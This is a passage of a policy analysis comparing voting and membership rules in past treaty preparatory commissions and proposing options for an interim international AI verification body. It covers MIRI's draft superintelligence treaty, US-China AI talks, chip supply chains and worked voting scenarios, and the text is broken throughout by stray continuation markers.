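The United States had no vote in the seabed commission, but it and other industrialised countries held up the mining system by withholding ratification and money. In the atomic energy commission, the dispute over Board elections ended once the leading powers on both sides agreed, because the agency needed all of them. In Intelsat, the United States had both a formal veto and a practical one, because it could refuse to accept permanent arrangements.

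### Why members who could win a vote seldom call one

Members may avoid a vote because winning it could drive away a state they need. For example, developing countries had a majority at the law of the sea conference, which wrote the seabed mining rules, and they wanted to decide by simple majority. *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (Lockwood Payton, 2010) recounts how the industrialised countries obtained a consensus procedure by refusing to negotiate without one. Developing countries could have outvoted them, but a treaty that the main maritime powers ignored would have been of little use.

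The conference also made it difficult to call a vote. According to the United Nations (2014), two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the states at the session, first had to agree that all efforts to reach agreement were exhausted. Calling a vote is easier in the test-ban commission, where a ruling by the chair is normally enough. When the conference finally voted in 1982, the majority won easily but without the support of the United States.

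Lockwood Payton argues more broadly that governments favour consensus when they expect to be in the minority, whether or not they are powerful. Rich countries want consensus where each state has one vote, because poorer countries can outvote them, and poorer countries want it for the same reason where votes depend on money, as at the International Monetary Fund. The argument fits Russia and China, which both asked for consensus in the high seas agreement's future bodies, where each party has one vote.

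Consensus also gave weaker governments some bargaining power in trade talks. In the 1980s a group of developing countries and middle powers blocked consensus on starting a new round of negotiations. The United States, the European Community and Japan wanted the round but would probably have lost a vote, so they agreed to add subjects that the objectors wanted.

Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power* (2002) is more sceptical about consensus in the same trade system, now the World Trade Organization. Steinberg argues that the United States and the European Community dominated the agenda because of their power outside the meeting room, and that they kept the consensus rule partly because they could use it to learn what other governments would accept. On this view consensus is "organized hypocrisy", because it makes unequal members appear equal.

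Enforcement is another reason for caution. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* models sovereign states that cannot be forced to follow a collective decision, and uses this to help explain why so many organisations require unanimity. A government that loses a vote will comply only if it values staying in the organisation more than the point it lost. Compliance can reasonably be expected when the vote is about who heads the secretariat, but much less so when it is about inspecting the government's own weapons.

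The opposing view is that objectors are more cooperative if they know they can be outvoted. Ehlermann and Ehring's *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) argues that consensus favours the status quo and that some members find it easier than others to maintain a veto. It recommends backing the search for consensus with "a visible shadow of a vote".

The test-ban commission provides some support for this. Israel, which the other members could have outvoted, let the 2010 amendment on observers pass by consensus. In October 2020, members voted on which debtors could help choose the executive secretary. They settled the same question by consensus on 26 March 2021, according to Arms Control Today. They invited every state that had taken part in the December ballot, along with new signatories and states that had since paid, and agreed to start voting by 17 May. Members may have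 been more flexible because they had seen one side lose in October. But the incumbent's term was also about to end, and a deadlock could have left the commission without a head.

The chemical weapons commission is evidence against the view that the threat of a vote makes objectors compromise. Its members probably had the right to vote but never used it, and they left 63 issues unresolved. Objectors are unlikely to worry about a vote that nobody expects. The threat also seems to work better against governments that depend on the organisation than against those it depends on. Israel could not stop the observer amendment, but the United States won a compromise on inspection costs even though most parties opposed its proposal.

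### Three explanations of delay

The voting rule explains little about how long these bodies lasted. The atomic energy commission adopted its main report unanimously and finished in less than a year. The chemical weapons and Criminal Court commissions worked by consensus and closed within about four years. The test-ban commission can vote and has lasted thirty years.

The decision rule does affect which questions remain open. The consensus requirement helped leave the high seas conference's rules unsettled, and Intelsat's formula protected American control until the United States agreed to change it.

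Deadlines better explain whether individual disputes get settled. The atomic energy and test-ban commissions both settled the disputes in the table shortly before a deadline, and the Criminal Court's commission finished its two main texts on time. Test-ban members are still arguing about the guidance on xenon measurements, which has no deadline.

A deadline is not enough to produce agreement if the holdouts lose nothing by missing it. Intelsat's members missed their target for permanent arrangements while the interim rules still suited the United States, and the high seas conference can open under older rules if members have not agreed on new ones. Deadlines can also encourage members to record a disagreement instead of resolving it, as happened in the chemical weapons commission.

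The absence of a key state caused long delays only where other states needed that state. Governments spent four years in talks outside the commission rewriting the seabed rules, partly to attract the United States. But the Criminal Court opened without the United States or China, and Intelsat launched satellites without the Soviet Union. The test-ban commission has lasted so long partly because the United States and China have not ratified the treaty, even though both have had seats on the commission throughout.

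These cases suggest that when members settle a dispute depends more on deadlines than on voting rules, and that how long a commission lasts depends most on the treaty's entry-into-force clause. The effects of deadlines and the clause are hard to separate in the test-ban case, because the treaty has no date for entry into force and disputes in Vienna therefore rarely face the kind of deadline that ended arguments over chemical weapons.

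### How much seven cases can prove

These seven bodies are not a random sample, because they attract attention for their unusual rules or quarrels, and a commission that worked quietly would be less likely to be included. All seven were also actually created, so they provide no evidence of how often disputes over seats or votes stop governments from creating a body at all. Lockwood Payton used a much larger set of organisations, but studied why governments adopt consensus procedures, not how quickly they make decisions afterwards.

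One case, the atomic energy commission, is enough to show that unanimity need not be slow, even between rivals, although its members postponed the difficult question of safeguards. But seven cases are too few to show how much time a deadline saves, or whether a vote that was never held would have ended a dispute or driven a participant out.

The test-ban and chemical weapons commissions are the fairest pair to compare, because their rules were similar and the United States, Russia and China belonged to both. The treaties' different entry-into-force clauses probably explain much of why the chemical weapons commission lasted four years and the test-ban commission has lasted thirty, but governments may also have been more willing to give up chemical weapons than the option of testing nuclear ones.

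## Proposed AI verification bodies and the positions of the United States and China

The seven bodies compared so far all worked from a text that governments had negotiated. No treaty yet limits the training of advanced AI, so detailed rules for a verification body have to come from researchers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, an American non-profit, expects catastrophe if companies use current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Under the draft, the United States and China would jointly run the treaty's organisation, and either could block almost any decision.

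### Why verification depends on two governments

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped developing more advanced AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only these two countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. MIRI's later *Summary* still puts the two countries ahead of the rest "by a substantial margin".

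Verification also needs help from the government of the country where the computers are located. Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips, and the largest data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think finding those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Finding smaller sites would require sales records, compulsory reporting and police powers, which only the local government has.

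The United States has better access to chips. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also said that China had ordered few of them while it built its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending his government's export controls, so he may have overstated how far behind China's industry is.

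That week the US Commerce Department also moved to restrict China's use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. A verification body that counted only the chips in China would miss the work Chinese companies do on these rented machines.

### The states that make the chips

Most AI chips depend on a few companies outside the United States and China. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority, but TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them, mostly with a process that probably only two or three of its factories support. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies, the largest of them South Korean, dominate the fast memory these chips need, and Japanese companies supply much of the machinery and materials for chip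 factories.

Inspectors could therefore record new chips at a few factories and track them to the data centres that install them. This will become less reliable if China's chip industry grows, because more of the world's chips would come from factories that only China could open to inspectors.

The draft gives the supply-chain states duties but no vote. A sale of chipmaking equipment would need approval from both the United States and China, even if the buyer and seller had joined the agreement. For example, if the Netherlands joined, it would still need China's consent before ASML could ship a machine to South Korea.

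Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join once they understand the risks of AI better and conclude that governments have to coordinate. They also suggest offering security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing sanctions if necessary. Under the draft, members could buy AI chips and non-members generally could not. This incentive seems weakest for the states whose cooperation matters most, since they already make the chips or the equipment used to make them. These governments would have the most influence before they joined, when they could ask for a seat in return for access to their factories.

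Taiwan is a special case because China does not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement under which Taiwan lets the IAEA inspect its facilities through an agreement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. A similar arrangement for AI would give inspectors access to TSMC, though Taiwan would have no formal say in the rules.

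### A council of two

The draft's Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China. The smallest of the preparatory commissions, for the IAEA, had 18 members. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget, approve challenge inspections and appoint a director-general for a four-year term, renewable once. All these decisions need consensus, and the draft does not provide for a vote if consensus fails.

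A Coalition Technical Body, led by the director-general, would do the daily work of tracking chips, checking how data centres use them and updating technical definitions. Its changes would not need the council's prior approval, but either council member could veto them.

| Decision | Who makes it | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Budget and overall policy | Council | The proposal fails |
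| Challenge inspection | Council | No inspection |
| Change to a technical definition | Technical body | Either can veto it |
| Emergency change to a key threshold | Director-general | It lapses after 30 days |
| Training run large enough to need approval | American and Chinese inspectors at the site | The run does not start |
| Sale of chipmaking equipment between members | Council | No sale |
| Amendment to the agreement | Council | The text stays as it is |

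Other governments that joined could request inspections, raise disputes and suggest amendments, and they would attend a review conference every three years. The council could invite some of them to its discussions and share sensitive information with them. They would be much like observers in a preparatory commission, except that the agreement would bind them.

Only council members would pay assessed contributions, and they would have to agree on the scale between themselves. The draft sets no penalty for late payment and does not say whether the old budget would continue if the two members could not agree on a new one.

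Scher and colleagues argue that the council reflects where power over AI lies, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when few governments must approve changes. They leave room for more members but deliberately name none. Each new member would receive a veto, so expanding the council to make it more representative would also make deadlock more likely.

### What the director could change alone

If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general could immediately change the limits on training, the size of the chip clusters that governments must declare, or the boundaries of banned research. Neither the United States nor China could block the change in advance, but it would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

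The draft measures training in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². Governments must declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen of these chips, working at half their top speed on low-precision arithmetic, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The time they need to reach a threshold of *F* operations is

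*t* = *F* / (1.6 × 10¹⁶) seconds.

This gives about a week for the lower threshold and two years for the higher one. An undeclared cluster could therefore run some training that requires approval without getting it, but would take a long time to complete any training the draft bans outright.

Scher and colleagues say the limit on undeclared clusters may have to fall to eight chips, which would double these times. A director who feared cheating with small clusters could order this change alone. But 30 days may be too short for the order to have much effect. The draft gives governments 120 days to register their clusters at the start and lets them update the register every 90 days, so the order could lapse before anyone had declared the newly covered chips.

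The draft gives each council member a general veto over the technical body's decisions, but it also does not say whether a government could use that veto to stop an emergency change before the 30 days ended. Dismissing the director instead would not be easy, because both governments would have to agree.

### What a veto over inspections means

Because the council must approve every challenge inspection, the United States and China could each refuse one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council's members vote to stop it.

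Once the council approved an inspection, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Inspectors could carry out at most 20 of these inspections a year in any one country, and both the host and the requesting government would have to accept the team.

The draft makes up for the veto in several ways. Inspectors could monitor declared data centres continuously without asking the council each time. Both powers would also run their own intelligence operations, and the technical body would have to give them all its information unfiltered. A government that refused an inspection could expect the other to draw its own conclusions.

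If suspicion remained, the draft would allow sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. The council would review any such action afterwards, but probably could not condemn one by the United States or China without that government's consent. The veto therefore removes a fairly safe way to settle a suspicion while leaving some very dangerous ones available. Scher and colleagues reply that governments will act against serious threats regardless of any treaty, and that written conditions would at least limit what they do.

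Unanimity also makes it hard to tighten the limits. Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule for amendments because it would stop governments from relaxing the agreement under short-term pressure. But they cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 9 × 10²⁴ operations when the agreement began would need only 10²⁴, the most the draft allows, two years later. The draft bans research into such methods to slow this, but if some research continued anyway, a government that preferred looser limits would only have to veto any tightening.

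### The time before the agreement binds

The draft's fifteen articles do not specify how the agreement would enter into force, including which governments would have to ratify it first, and they do not create a preparatory commission. But the 120-day period for registering chip clusters starts when the agreement takes effect, and the technical body would need staff, inspectors and secure ways to handle data almost immediately.

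Some of the tools would take much longer than that to build. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop chips that inspectors could monitor remotely even if a government tried to cheat covertly. Adding this capability to existing chips might take one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Until then, inspectors would need regular physical access to data centres.

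The draft's appendices suggest work that governments could do in the meantime. They could map where chips are, develop tamper-resistant monitoring, and pay for trial inspections based on satellite images and public information. The appendices also describe a path in stages, which Scher and colleagues present as a hypothetical scenario and not as a recommendation:

1. The two leaders promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as striking first at critical infrastructure with AI-driven cyberattacks. Both countries start tracking chips and researching verification.
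2. They set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems every year, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect, with other countries as members.

In the third stage, the United States and China would do much of an interim verification body's work, mainly between themselves. Other governments could join the research and make their own commitments, but the two powers might already have settled the methods by then. If one of those methods required access to TSMC's factories or ASML's sales records, the two would have to involve Taiwan or the Netherlands earlier.

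### Who belongs to other AI bodies

China has founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, which accounts for 28 of the 29. The United States is not among those named, and few of its main allies could be among the founders.

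The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reports in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) that WAICO will promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". These aims do not include inspecting data centres or limiting training, and Xinhua does not explain how members will vote. WAICO could help governments agree on standards, but it would need new powers and new members before it could verify an agreement that included the United States.

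The United Nations has two bodies with much wider participation. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a dialogue on AI governance for all member states and a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and not for their governments. A separate network of national AI safety institutes, which study and test advanced models, began in November 2024. Its ten initial members included the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and South Korea, but not China.

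| Body | Members | United States | China | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council in MIRI's draft | Two at first | Member with a veto | Member with a veto | Running a binding agreement |
| WAICO | 29 founders | Not a named founder | Founder and host | Cooperation on AI |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | No government seat | No government seat | Scientific advice |
| UN dialogue | Open to all UN members | May take part | May take part | Discussion |
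| Safety institute network | Ten founders | Founder | Not a founder | Shared research and testing |

The network has the most relevant technical experience, because its members already test AI models. It includes Japan and South Korea, and the Netherlands indirectly through the European Union. Without China, it could develop testing methods but not try them in Chinese data centres.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

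The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the dialogue would continue and that the two sides would open a channel for reporting AI incidents. China confirmed this the next day.

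The two governments' accounts differ on what to call the technology. President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term. The Chinese statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still says "AI". This does little harm in an announcement, but a treaty would need agreed definitions for inspectors to know what to look for.

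In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in control, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still left out many practical details, including who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

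Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on AI safety but gives no terms for it. Bessent's account is more specific and seems safer to rely on. In the remarks AsiaOne reports, he did not say whether the two governments had held the further round of dialogue they had promised for November.

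The two governments have therefore taken some of the early steps in MIRI's scenario, including a promise by their leaders on military use and a channel for warnings. They have not announced any exchange of information about chips or any limits on training. They also still distrust each other on cyberattacks, the subject of one of their first promises in the scenario. Bessent said after the summit that "dangerous" Chinese models were already being used in such attacks.

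### What each government says it wants

Trump said at the summit of Pacific Rim leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States was against global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September, when he agreed to the incident channel, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

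His administration seems more comfortable with arrangements between two governments than with a large organisation, so in that respect a council of two would suit it better than a UN body. But MIRI's draft would stop American companies from training larger models, and Scher and colleagues accept that the draft would give up the United States' lead. The choice of voting rule would probably not overcome that objection.

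China says it wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. WAICO is separate from the UN, but its founding agreement includes a promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. Xi described WAICO as an answer to the "Global South" (developing countries). At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that a handful of countries could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

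China might find it awkward to defend a council that excluded the other founders of WAICO. Still, it has been willing to deal directly with the United States. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to work together on AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. China could support the UN in public and still accept a veto in a smaller body, as it does in the UN Security Council.

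Trade disputes could interrupt these talks. China's commerce ministry described the first AI dialogue as part of the trade consultations, and Bessent, who speaks for the American side, is responsible for economic policy. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new American chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal among the threats to better relations. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

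On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. The United States, China, Japan and South Korea are members, and the European Union can speak for the Netherlands, but Taiwan has no seat.

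## Membership and voting rules for an interim AI verification body: the options tested

No interim AI verification body exists, so we can only infer from other organisations how the United States or China would behave in one. A good design would give both governments a reason to join without letting either stop all the work. These aims conflict because control over decisions would probably attract a hesitant government most.

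### Four ways to choose the members

If an AI agreement has been opened for signature but has not yet entered into force, the simplest design for an interim body gives every signatory a seat, as the test-ban commission does. A hesitant United States or China would get a say over budgets and inspection methods without ratifying, which would suit an American president who could not win the two-thirds Senate vote needed for ratification. But the same government could also object to decisions for decades without accepting any limit on its own AI companies. A government that refused to sign would have no seat, and President Trump's opposition to global AI rules creates a real risk that the United States would not sign.

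A body open to all states would admit that government anyway. American experts could argue about how to measure computing power, as American lawyers once argued about the International Criminal Court's definitions of crimes, while their government insisted it had agreed to nothing. But a government could then block rules it never intended to follow. A cut-off date for non-signatories, like the high seas commission's, would help only if the body could manage without them, and an AI body could hardly manage without the United States or China.

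A small founding group might have a dozen members, including the two powers and some of the states that make chips and chipmaking equipment. Fewer delegations would see sensitive information about data centres, which both powers would probably welcome. Each power would also find it easier to block proposals. If 12 members had one vote each and decisions needed a two-thirds majority, five no votes would defeat a proposal, so either power would need only four allies. In a body of 40 under the same rule, it would need 13. Taiwan would need a separate arrangement under any of these designs, but its absence would be most awkward in a small group whose members were chosen partly for their role in making chips.

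Signatories could also admit states that host relevant facilities as observers, adapting the test-ban commission's rule for countries with monitoring stations. A power that refused to sign could then send technicians to meetings and learn what inspectors would want to see. As an observer, it could obstruct only by keeping inspectors out of its own data centres, which it could do under any design. The signatories could still decide how much it heard and said. The Global Environment Facility's council rules (GEF, 2024) distinguish between people who "attend", and may speak if the chair invites them, and those who only "observe". An AI body could let host states speak at technical meetings but only watch the budget debate.

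If one power will not sign, this is probably the best design available. But it might make staying outside too comfortable, because an observer would learn much of what members learn without paying dues. Members could reduce that advantage by sharing the results of trial inspections only with governments that had hosted one.

### Why the voting rule has to come first

Members who start with pure consensus may never be able to adopt majority voting. Kemp (2014), in *Framework for the Future*, describes how Saudi Arabia blocked the UN climate convention's rules of procedure before the first conference of its parties because the rules included options for majority voting. The parties have made substantive decisions by consensus ever since. Mexico and Papua New Guinea proposed majority voting in 2011, but discussions at two later conferences produced no agreement. Kemp adds that the biodiversity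 convention and two conventions on chemicals also worked under interim rules because of disputes about voting.

Governments still resist moving beyond consensus. Before the high seas commission's last session, Cremers, Rochette and Gindt (2026) argued in *The third BBNJ Agreement Preparatory Committee* that members should keep majority voting available to avoid deadlock. They noted that moving beyond consensus was also causing tension in talks on plastic pollution and in a new scientific panel on chemicals. An AI body's founders would therefore do well to put any voting rules they want in the founding text, since any member that benefits from a veto could later refuse to give it up.

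### How a double majority works

A double majority requires a proposal to win two separate counts. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, uses one for its Multilateral Fund. The fund pays developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*, seven developing countries and seven other countries run the fund. They seek consensus first. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority of each group.

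When all 14 members vote, a proposal therefore needs at least ten yes votes, including at least four from each group. A proposal backed by all seven donors and only three developing countries would fail, because three of seven is not a majority. The rule ensures that "neither donors nor recipients dominate", according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*.

Both sides accepted this because each needed the other. Rich countries wanted votes in proportion to financial contributions, as at the World Bank, while developing countries wanted one vote per country, as at the UN (Jakobeit 2004, *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank*). Developing countries had unusual bargaining power because rich countries could not protect the global environment without their help.

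The Global Environment Facility made a similar bargain in 1994. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025* (2025), it replaced the World Bank's weighted voting after developing countries called for more democratic decisions. Its council now seeks consensus, but any member can require a vote on a substantive matter if efforts to agree fail. The proposal then passes only if its supporters make up 60 per cent of the participating countries and have provided 60 per cent of all contributions, according to GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023).

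The facility had never held a formal vote when Jakobeit wrote, and Kemp reported ten years later that all decisions in the facility and under the Montreal Protocol had been made by consensus. Kemp concludes that the possibility of a vote deters members from blocking, and Jakobeit similarly thinks it makes members consider both groups' views. But the record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the facility's members normally receive a written motion at one meeting and vote at the next, about six months later. They also spend most of their time dividing up money, which is easier to compromise over than inspections.

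### Which two groups an AI body would need

The Multilateral Fund grouped countries by the division that mattered, separating those that paid from those that had to change their industries. In AI, the two governments that most need each other's cooperation would probably fall into the same group, the states with the most computing power. If that group had ten members and all of them voted, either government would need four allies in the group to block a decision. A double majority of this kind protects each group as a whole, but the other members of the group could still outvote both governments.

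Members could instead form one group around each power. Each power could then block decisions more easily, but third countries would have to choose a side, and many would refuse. South Korea, for example, is allied with the United States and trades heavily with China.

A third option is to copy the Global Environment Facility's voting rule but weight votes by computing power instead of money. The Montreal Protocol is a precedent for weighting votes by the activity a treaty restricts. Its original 1987 text (EUR-Lex, *Montreal Protocol*) let the parties cancel a planned 50 per cent cut in the controlled chemicals only by a two-thirds majority that also represented two-thirds of the parties' consumption of them.

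If the United States had half of the members' computing power and China a quarter, a 60 per cent threshold would let the United States block any decision alone, because the other members would have only 50 per cent of the votes. China would be unlikely to accept this, since it could not block a decision that all the other members supported with their 75 per cent. One advantage of the formula is that governments would gain votes by declaring their chips. But it would also encourage them to exaggerate, so inspectors would have to check the voting weights before anyone could trust a vote.

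### A 40-member body in four situations

This example tests five rules on a body with 40 members, including both powers. The numbers are illustrative, and every member votes yes or no.

- Pure consensus: one objection defeats a proposal.
- Consensus with a vote behind it: two-thirds can adopt a proposal if consensus fails.
- Two-state veto: two-thirds can adopt a proposal unless the United States or China votes no.
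- Weighted votes: each power has 19 votes and every other member has one, so the two powers together have as many votes as the other 38 members. A proposal needs two-thirds of the votes.
- Double majority: a proposal needs two-thirds of the members, including a majority of the ten with the most AI computing or chipmaking and a majority of the other 30. Both powers are among the ten.

In the first situation, both powers are members, and one votes against the budget along with five allies, two of whom are from the group of ten. In the second, the same six members vote no, but the other power is only an observer. In the third, both powers are absent, and only the five allies vote no. In the fourth, the two powers agree on an inspection plan, but only 13 other members support it, five of them from the group of ten.

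| Rule | One power opposes the budget | The same, with the other power an observer | Both powers absent | Both powers agree, most others object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure consensus | 34–6, fails | 33–6, fails | 33–5, fails | 15–25, fails |
| Two-thirds vote | 34–6, passes | 33–6, passes | 33–5, passes | 15–25, fails |
| Two-state veto | 34–6, vetoed | 33–6, vetoed | 33–5, passes | 15–25, fails |
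| Weighted votes | 52–24, passes | 33–24, fails | 33–5, passes | 51–25, passes |
| Double majority | 34–6 (7–3 and 27–3), passes | 33–6 (6–3 and 27–3), passes | 33–5 (6–2 and 27–3), passes | 15–25 (7–3 and 8–22), fails |

The figures in brackets show the vote in the group of ten, then the vote among the other 30. The group of ten is smaller when a power is missing.

Passing the budget over one power's opposition would not guarantee the money. Suppose members wanted to raise spending from $100 million to $110 million, and the opposing power owed 22 per cent of the total. If it lost the vote and then refused to pay, the body would collect $85.8 million. If the others dropped the increase and it paid, the body would collect $100 million. For an increase *g* and a contributor with a share *s*, the majority gains by winning such a vote only if

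(1 + *g*)(1 − *s*) > 1.

For a government with a 22 per cent share, the increase would have to exceed about 28 per cent. A government may still pay after losing a vote, or withhold payment after winning one, but the calculation shows why a majority might sensibly give way on a small increase. If the budget failed under consensus or the veto, the body could continue its work only if it had some way to keep spending.

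When one power is only an observer, weighted votes give the other far more influence than the designers intended. The participating power has 19 of the remaining 57 votes, so it needs just one ally to block a decision. A weighted system would therefore need to cap any member's share of the votes cast. The two-state veto also becomes a privilege for one government, and its absent rival could cite this as a reason to stay out.

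Inspectors could still test methods in the data centres of a power that had joined, if that power let them. It would probably be reluctant to open its sites while its rival was only an observer, so pilot inspections might stop even if the voting rule allowed the budget to pass. The body could at least use the approved money to train staff and develop equipment.

With both powers absent, 38 governments could run trials in their own data centres and learn a good deal about measuring how operators use chips, but not whether those methods worked in American and Chinese facilities. Four of the five rules would let this work continue, but the two-state veto would have to be worded so that either power could block a decision by voting no. If it required both to vote yes, nothing could pass while one was away.

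In the fourth situation, only weighted votes would let the two powers use the body for their plan. The plan would pass by one vote, and the 25 members that lost might stop paying. Under the other rules, the majority could deny the two powers the body's staff and money, but the two could still inspect each other's data centres under a separate agreement. In the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose, the plan would pass.

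### Carrying over last year's budget

A body can keep spending at the previous year's level until members approve a new budget. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 participating states include the United States and Russia and adopt budgets by consensus, did this for several years. *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that several states vetoed the budget after 2021 and that the organisation ran on monthly allotments based on that year's total of just over €138 million. Its members approved a new budget on 19 March 2026 (OSCE, 2026).

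The carry-over kept the organisation open for more than four years, but in early 2026 its parliamentary assembly, OSCE PA, described the organisation as under "significant strain, financially as well as politically". The carry-over also did not protect it from pressure by a large contributor. SHR Monitor recounts that in 2025 the United States demanded a cut of at least €15 million and a return to the organisation's "core functions". The United States threatened to leave, and diplomats put the cut in the new budget at €15 million, according to The Star's *OSCE nations agree on first budget in five years* (2026).

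A frozen budget favours members who want to spend less, so an AI body could make its fallback budget more neutral by raising it with inflation. It would also need permission to move money between programmes, since a plan to test last year's chips could be out of date by the time members agreed on a new one. These two suggestions are inferences, but the OSCE's experience is good reason to plan for a deadlock of several years.

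### Provisional decisions and approval by silence

Technical decisions can take effect before members have formally approved them. The Multilateral Fund's committee, for example, adopts and amends its own rules of procedure provisionally, then submits them to the next annual meeting of the Protocol's parties for endorsement. The terms of reference set no date for unendorsed rules to lapse, whereas the emergency changes in MIRI's draft lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them.

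An interim AI body could adopt standards provisionally, to lapse after a year unless members confirm them. Experts might adopt a method for measuring a training run in January, inspectors would use it in trials, and members would decide in December whether to keep it. If confirmation required consensus, any member could still let the method lapse by withholding consent. But inspectors would have a year of results by then, and testing methods is much of the body's purpose. A two-thirds vote would make the arrangement stronger, because no single member could block confirmation.

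Approval by silence suits smaller decisions. If the Global Environment Facility's chief executive thinks a matter cannot wait for the next regular meeting but does not justify a special one, members receive a proposed decision and have at least two weeks to object. If nobody objects, the decision is approved. A decision with financial implications also requires replies from two-thirds of the members (22 of the 32), so members cannot approve spending by silence alone.

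One objection postpones the proposal to the next meeting. Members could vote on it there, because the usual requirement to circulate a motion one meeting earlier does not apply. An objector can therefore delay the proposal by about six months at most, provided the majority is willing to vote.

Under MIRI's draft, a technical body would keep a list of approved training methods that developers would have to follow in larger training runs. An interim body could update a trial version of such a list by silence, with each change taking effect unless a member objects. The United States or China could easily object, but each would have to do so in writing and method by method. That is at least harder than letting a whole subject drop off an agenda.

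### Voluntary money and separate rules

Voluntary funds let some governments pay for work when others will not. Cremers and colleagues explain that the high seas agreement provides for such a fund to help developing countries attend meetings. An AI body could use voluntary money for trial inspections in countries that had agreed to host them. But a fund supplied mostly by one power would make the other suspicious of the results. Equal contributions from both would be ideal, and funding from several smaller states might be a reasonable second choice.

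Members can also set different voting rules for different subjects. According to Jakobeit, the World Bank takes ordinary decisions by a simple majority of weighted votes, but requires 75 per cent for a capital increase, 80 per cent to add directors to its board, and 85 per cent plus three-fifths of the members to amend its founding articles. In 2004 the United States had 16.4 per cent of the votes, enough to block an amendment by itself, but not a loan. Kemp recommends larger majorities for financial and other substantial decisions in the climate talks, partly because governments are especially sensitive about voting on money.

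For an interim AI body, the rules might look like this.

| Subject | Possible rule | If members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Consensus, then two-thirds | Last year's budget continues, adjusted for prices |
| Standards | Experts adopt them provisionally; members confirm by a double majority | The standard lapses after a year |
| Access to facilities | The host government must consent | Inspectors test the method elsewhere |

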